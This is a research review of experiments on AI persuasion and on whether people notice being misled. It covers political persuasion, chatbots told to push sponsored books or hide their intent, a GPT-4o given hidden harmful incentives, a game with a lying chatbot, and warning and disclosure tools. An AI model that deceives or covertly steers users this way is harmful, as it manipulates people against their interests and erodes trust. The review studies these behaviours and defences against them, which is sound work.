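Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for the causes of persuasion on a much larger scale. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average version of the AI moved attitudes by 9.4 points. Many political issues have no correct answer, so such a shift isn't necessarily a mistake.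 Some factors mattered much more than others:

- **Conversation.** Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one.
- **Facts and evidence.** Telling the model to focus on information raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Storytelling and moral appeals did less.
- **Training.** Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Ten times more computing power in the initial training would add an estimated 1.6 points.
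- **Personalisation.** Giving models information about the user, such as age, party and existing views, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

Mercier seems to have been right that answering a person's objections helps, but knowing who the person is adds very little.

The most persuasive models included many checkable claims in their messages, but those claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may not have increased persuasion. Telling one model, Llama 3.1, to fabricate information produced more inaccurate claims but no more persuasion. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial persuasive effect remained.

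Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran similar tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Its advantage seems to come from how much it says. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Liu and colleagues had suspected that confident wording explained AI's advantage, because Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally". But the newer models were more persuasive than the humans even though they used fewer such words.

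In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Five to ten months later, among people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than any used in these experiments. The quiz results, the small effect of personalisation and the test of an accuracy instruction all come from experiments with models from 2025 or earlier. The findings that falsehoods can persuade as well as truths, and that the number of claims matters, also hold for models from 2026.

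### Whether belief change means vigilance failed

Suppose a model tells someone who is unsure about chemtrails that a named laboratory found aluminium in rain beneath flight paths. If she knows nothing about the chemistry of rain, coherence checking can't help her. If she also has some trust in the model, she should become somewhat more inclined to believe the theory, which is false, even though her vigilance has worked as Sperber and colleagues describe it.

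The experiments fit this explanation. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone with a firm opinion about the theory, which removed the people best equipped to reject false evidence. Among those who remained, truthful persuasion did not consistently produce a larger average change in belief than misleading persuasion. Truthful persuasion was more effective in the quiz, which included questions that people could answer for themselves. Richter and colleagues found the same contrast between firm and weak beliefs. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring what each participant knows about a topic before the model lies about it.

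Vigilance towards the source should also have protected people, but it worked less well. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. Yet in the first two experiments they rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as the one that debunked them, and thought its arguments were stronger. They had little basis for judging the model, since it had no apparent motive and most participants didn't know its track record.

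Across all four experiments, people who said they trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. The result for frequent users counts against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable. But the measure combines movement towards false beliefs with movement towards true ones, so someone who ignored everything a chatbot said would score as highly resistant. The result therefore isn't evidence that frequent users are more discerning.

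### When vigilance protects a false belief

People can also resist a chatbot that is telling the truth. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) use transcripts from the 2024 debunking experiment to examine how some participants pushed back. One complained that the chatbot "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Another was less willing than the chatbot to trust official government sources. Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

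These participants were vigilant towards the source, since they questioned the chatbot's competence and motives. But almost everything it said was true, so their vigilance helped them keep beliefs that were probably false. These cases fit well with Mercier's claim that people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

The quotations don't show how common each objection was or whether it caused the resistance. People may have decided first and found their reasons afterwards. The experiment offers some support for the role of trust, since participants who trusted AI and institutions more changed their beliefs more. Strong commitment weakened the effect, but people who called the conspiracy theory highly important to their worldview still moved by 5.8 points on average.

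### Elections and everyday use

Effects this large are hard to find outside the laboratory. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections, which some commentators had predicted would bring a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They conclude that AI mattered much less than familiar influences such as politicians' willingness to lie. Like Mercier, they cite the weak record of mass persuasion, including 40 field experiments in American general elections whose average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on their views of the candidates.

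This is good evidence against the fear that fake images and targeted messages would swing elections. But Mercier's attention argument is weaker for chatbots that people consult by choice, and many people use them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the US midterm elections that about half of American adults used chatbots, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that misinformation had led to threats of violence against election officials and that AI was part of the cause. Neither report measures whether a chatbot's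 answers changed anyone's vote.

Having people's attention also doesn't mean persuading them. Someone who asks a chatbot where to vote hasn't agreed to a fourteen-minute argument, and in ordinary use nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade her. But she may come back every day. The experiments tracked the effects of one or a few conversations, so they don't show whether the effects of hundreds of shorter ones would add up or whether users would learn to discount what the chatbot says.

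Election results can't settle this either. A small shift is hard to detect among everything else that influences voters. If a popular assistant leaned slightly to one side, so many people would use it that researchers would struggle to find a comparable group who hadn't. An experiment could create such a group, but only by misleading the other participants for months without correcting them, which no ethics board is likely to approve.

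## Studies of whether people notice that an AI is misleading them

The persuasion experiments measured how much people's beliefs changed, which is separate from whether they noticed they were being misled. A shopper can follow a biased recommendation without suspecting anything, or see through a sales pitch and buy the product anyway. To study noticing, researchers have to ask people if they thought the system was steering them, or test whether they can identify a liar.

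### People with no reason to suspect

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two shopping experiments with 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored", so a shopper unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

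Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
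| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made a significant difference only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, it made little difference which of the five models the shopper talked to.

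Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did named the sponsored books with an average accuracy of 80.1%, and multiplying the two figures gives the score of 17.9%. The score is low mainly because most people did not notice any bias. Since 61% chose a sponsored book and only 22% reported bias, at least 39% chose one without reporting any, though some of them would have picked the same book anyway.

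Checking facts would not have helped these shoppers much, because the models rarely invented anything outright. They praised the sponsored books and wrote more about them, but the tactic most strongly associated with success was adding caveats and warnings to the other books. To notice this, a shopper would have to compare the chatbot's descriptions of several books and ask why some were so much more negative.

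When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, only 14.6% of people reported bias, but it also persuaded fewer of them. It raised the choice of sponsored books by 14 percentage points over neutral descriptions, compared with 34 points without those instructions. An advertiser who hid the chatbot's intent for fear of exposure would therefore lose about 60% of the gain, though the remaining 14 points would still be worth a lot. This loss gives some support to Sperber's view that vigilant audiences restrain speakers.

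The labels and warning didn't significantly reduce persuasion. They roughly doubled the detection score, to 35.1%, which still seems low for people who had been told about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Shoppers may also not have thought of openly labelled advertising as bias, so the score may understate what they noticed.

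It isn't clear that the persuaded shoppers made a mistake. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book, with no significant differences between conditions. Learning which books were sponsored lowered this share by only about five points among people who had faced a persuasive chatbot. This resembles Mercier's example of near-identical toothpastes, where a buyer loses nothing by responding to an advertisement. A real sponsor, however, could pay to promote something worse or more expensive. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed an easy way to check the chatbot's advice.

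*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) shows the potential for harm more clearly. In its experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. The model had a harmful hidden incentive in some conversations, such as encouraging high-risk investments, and a benign incentive or none in others. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that a participant's beliefs would move towards the harmful one. If one person in three would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would make it one in two. Participants' beliefs on the topic moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, but this figure greatly overstates the effect of manipulation because it counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with no hidden incentive.

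Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing automated methods for detecting manipulative language could predict how much each person's belief would change. Most could not, and the best predictor, a general rating of how persuasive the model was, did so only weakly. Watching for manipulative phrases may therefore offer little protection, since how manipulative a conversation sounds is a poor guide to its effect. However, GPT-4o did the rating, and even trained human readers often disagreed about which tactic a message used.

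### People told to look for a liar

The shoppers may only have lacked a reason to be suspicious. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested people who knew that one of two chatbots was a liar. At an Italian science festival, players questioned both chatbots about a fictional crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but one was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before shutting off the one they thought was deceptive.

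Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, when guessing would give 50%. If the games were independent, the standard error is √(0.566 × 0.434 / 415), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the same person could play more than once. Players probably did better than chance, but only slightly. They would have got the same score if 13% of them had known the answer and the rest had guessed, with half of those guesses correct. Their score is close to the 54% that people typically achieve when judging whether another person is lying.

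Asking more questions didn't help, and players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused a chatbot of lying were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for the rest. Making the accusation may have lowered their accuracy, although a gap this size could be due to chance.

The chatbots' writing contained clues. The deceptive one asked questions back three times as often, hedged in 30% of its answers compared with 17%, and wrote slightly shorter answers. A statistical model that combined such clues identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games. But the researchers had trained the model on other games in which they knew which chatbot was deceptive, while players had no examples to learn from. So the text contained useful information, but an untrained person might not have been able to find it in a few minutes. Always picking the chatbot that wrote less would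 have been right 60.8% of the time, not much better than the players. The clues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 and to these stories.

The game leaves out most of what Sperber and colleagues say listeners rely on. The facts are invented, so players have few background beliefs to check the answers against. Neither chatbot has a track record, and four questions are too few to establish one. Players can't use motive to tell the chatbots apart either, because both are instructed to persuade the player to shut off the other. Players can only look for inconsistencies and judge how the chatbots sound, which people are known to be bad at. The game also can't measure false alarms, because players know that exactly one of the two chatbots is lying. In ordinary life, people have to decide whether a chatbot is misleading them at all, and they can wrongly distrust an honest one.

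### What helps people resist

The simplest remedy is to warn people that AI can be wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 people. In the first, participants read a one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics. The article influenced their reasoning whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

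Before reading the article, some participants read a passage warning that AI can repeat human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. This lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on them. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested debunking, or correcting misinformation after people have read it. Debunking reduced the article's influence, and combining it with the warning passage eliminated that influence.

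The warning gave readers a reason to doubt AI but didn't help them find what was wrong with this article. It seems to have changed their opinion of AI more than their judgement of the article. Spearing and colleagues did not include an accurate AI article on the same subject, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would also have made people reject accurate information.

A warning may work better if it arrives during the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot was scripted to manipulate the user in 10 of its 28 messages, for example by flattering them, favouring one brand or claiming to have human memories. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of these 10. Flagging was optional, so some may have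 noticed manipulation without flagging it.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help, and two learned about manipulation tactics beforehand. The other two saw an animated dog bark whenever a separate AI model detected manipulation, and one of these groups also had to type a response before continuing. People without help followed 71.7% of the recommendations that came with manipulation. Among people who could dismiss the dog's warnings without typing, this fell to 53.7%, the only statistically significant improvement. But this group didn't flag more messages than people without help, or report more awareness of manipulation. Having to type a response brought no additional benefit.

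One of the choices provides some evidence of better discernment. The chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than another one nearby, so turning it down was clearly the better choice. Half of the people without help (15) chose the recommended hotel, compared with 13% (four) of those who saw dismissable warnings. It's less clear that resisting most of the other recommendations showed good judgement, since a suggestion that follows a compliment can still be sensible.

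The warnings were also often wrong. Among people who could dismiss them, the dog barked at about nine of the ten scripted manipulations on average, but also at four of the 18 other messages. Someone who rejected everything the dog barked at would avoid most of the bad advice but also lose some good advice. To show that the warnings improved discernment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues would need evidence that people remained just as willing to follow harmless suggestions.

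Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave people much more specific information. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a version of Shen and colleagues' manipulative chatbot that always had a harmful incentive. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies for them, and they could click on a tagged reply to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the incentive behind it. People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without these disclosures, compared with 3.3 points with them.

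This is good evidence that people can be vigilant towards a chatbot once they know its motive. But Michaelian's objection to the puppet experiments also applies here, because the researchers had told participants who was deceiving them. The researchers could do this accurately because the chatbot wrote down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the interface read that plan. An outside tool would have only the conversation to work from. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to identify tactics and incentives from the text alone, its answers barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

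Even with the disclosures, users challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed what it said in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%. The small change in belief suggests that many users discounted its advice without saying so.

The experiment can't show whether the disclosures would reduce people's trust in an honest chatbot, because every participant talked to a manipulative one. Some of the suspicion seems to have spread, though. People who saw the disclosures rated the chatbot lower on everything, including capability. By the end of the study, their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind had also fallen more than that of participants who didn't see them. This could be a reasonable lesson from the experience, but it could also make them less willing to accept good advice.

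These disclosures worked well, while the "Sponsored" labels had little effect. One possible reason is that the labels identified the promoted books without explaining how the chatbot was favouring them. Another is that the shoppers had less reason to resist. A sponsored book was as good as any other, so a shopper could know about the sponsor and reasonably not care, whereas the advice in the second experiment was designed to harm the person who followed it.

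### Recognising AI, motives and falsehoods

People can use three different skills to notice that an AI is misleading them: recognising that a text came from an AI, that its source has a motive, and that a claim is false. Someone who is good at one isn't necessarily good at the others.

People are not very good at recognising AI text. Spearing and colleagues cite a study by Heppell and colleagues in which participants were only 59% accurate at identifying AI-written misinformation about the war in Ukraine. But better recognition might not protect them. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* describes an experiment in which 99 Polish students each read a dialogue about exercise and mental health. About 62% realised that an AI was involved, and they found the advice about as credible as the other students did. Anyone who opens a chatbot knows that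 an AI is answering, so the ability to recognise AI text matters mainly for articles, posts and messages whose author is unclear.

The same students were better at recognising falsehoods. They rated the credibility of an accurate dialogue at 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 for one claiming that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and 3.4 for one about muscles generating electromagnetic fields that realign the nerves. Students with more intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their own beliefs might be wrong, rated the two pseudoscientific dialogues lower but not the accurate one. That would indicate discernment rather than blanket distrust, but the evidence is only suggestive because 33 students read each dialogue and there was only one dialogue of each kind. The correlation between humility and credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the accurate dialogue and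 the most extreme one, though it did differ when the two pseudoscientific dialogues were pooled. Humbler students may also have known more about science, which could explain their lower ratings.

A chatbot's hidden incentive is probably harder to spot from the conversation alone than a false claim. A false claim may contradict something the user knows, while an incentive may show only in which options the chatbot praises and which it plays down. Smith and colleagues could reveal the incentive because they had given it to the chatbot. In ordinary use, disclosure would have to come from the company that runs the chatbot, which may profit from the incentive.
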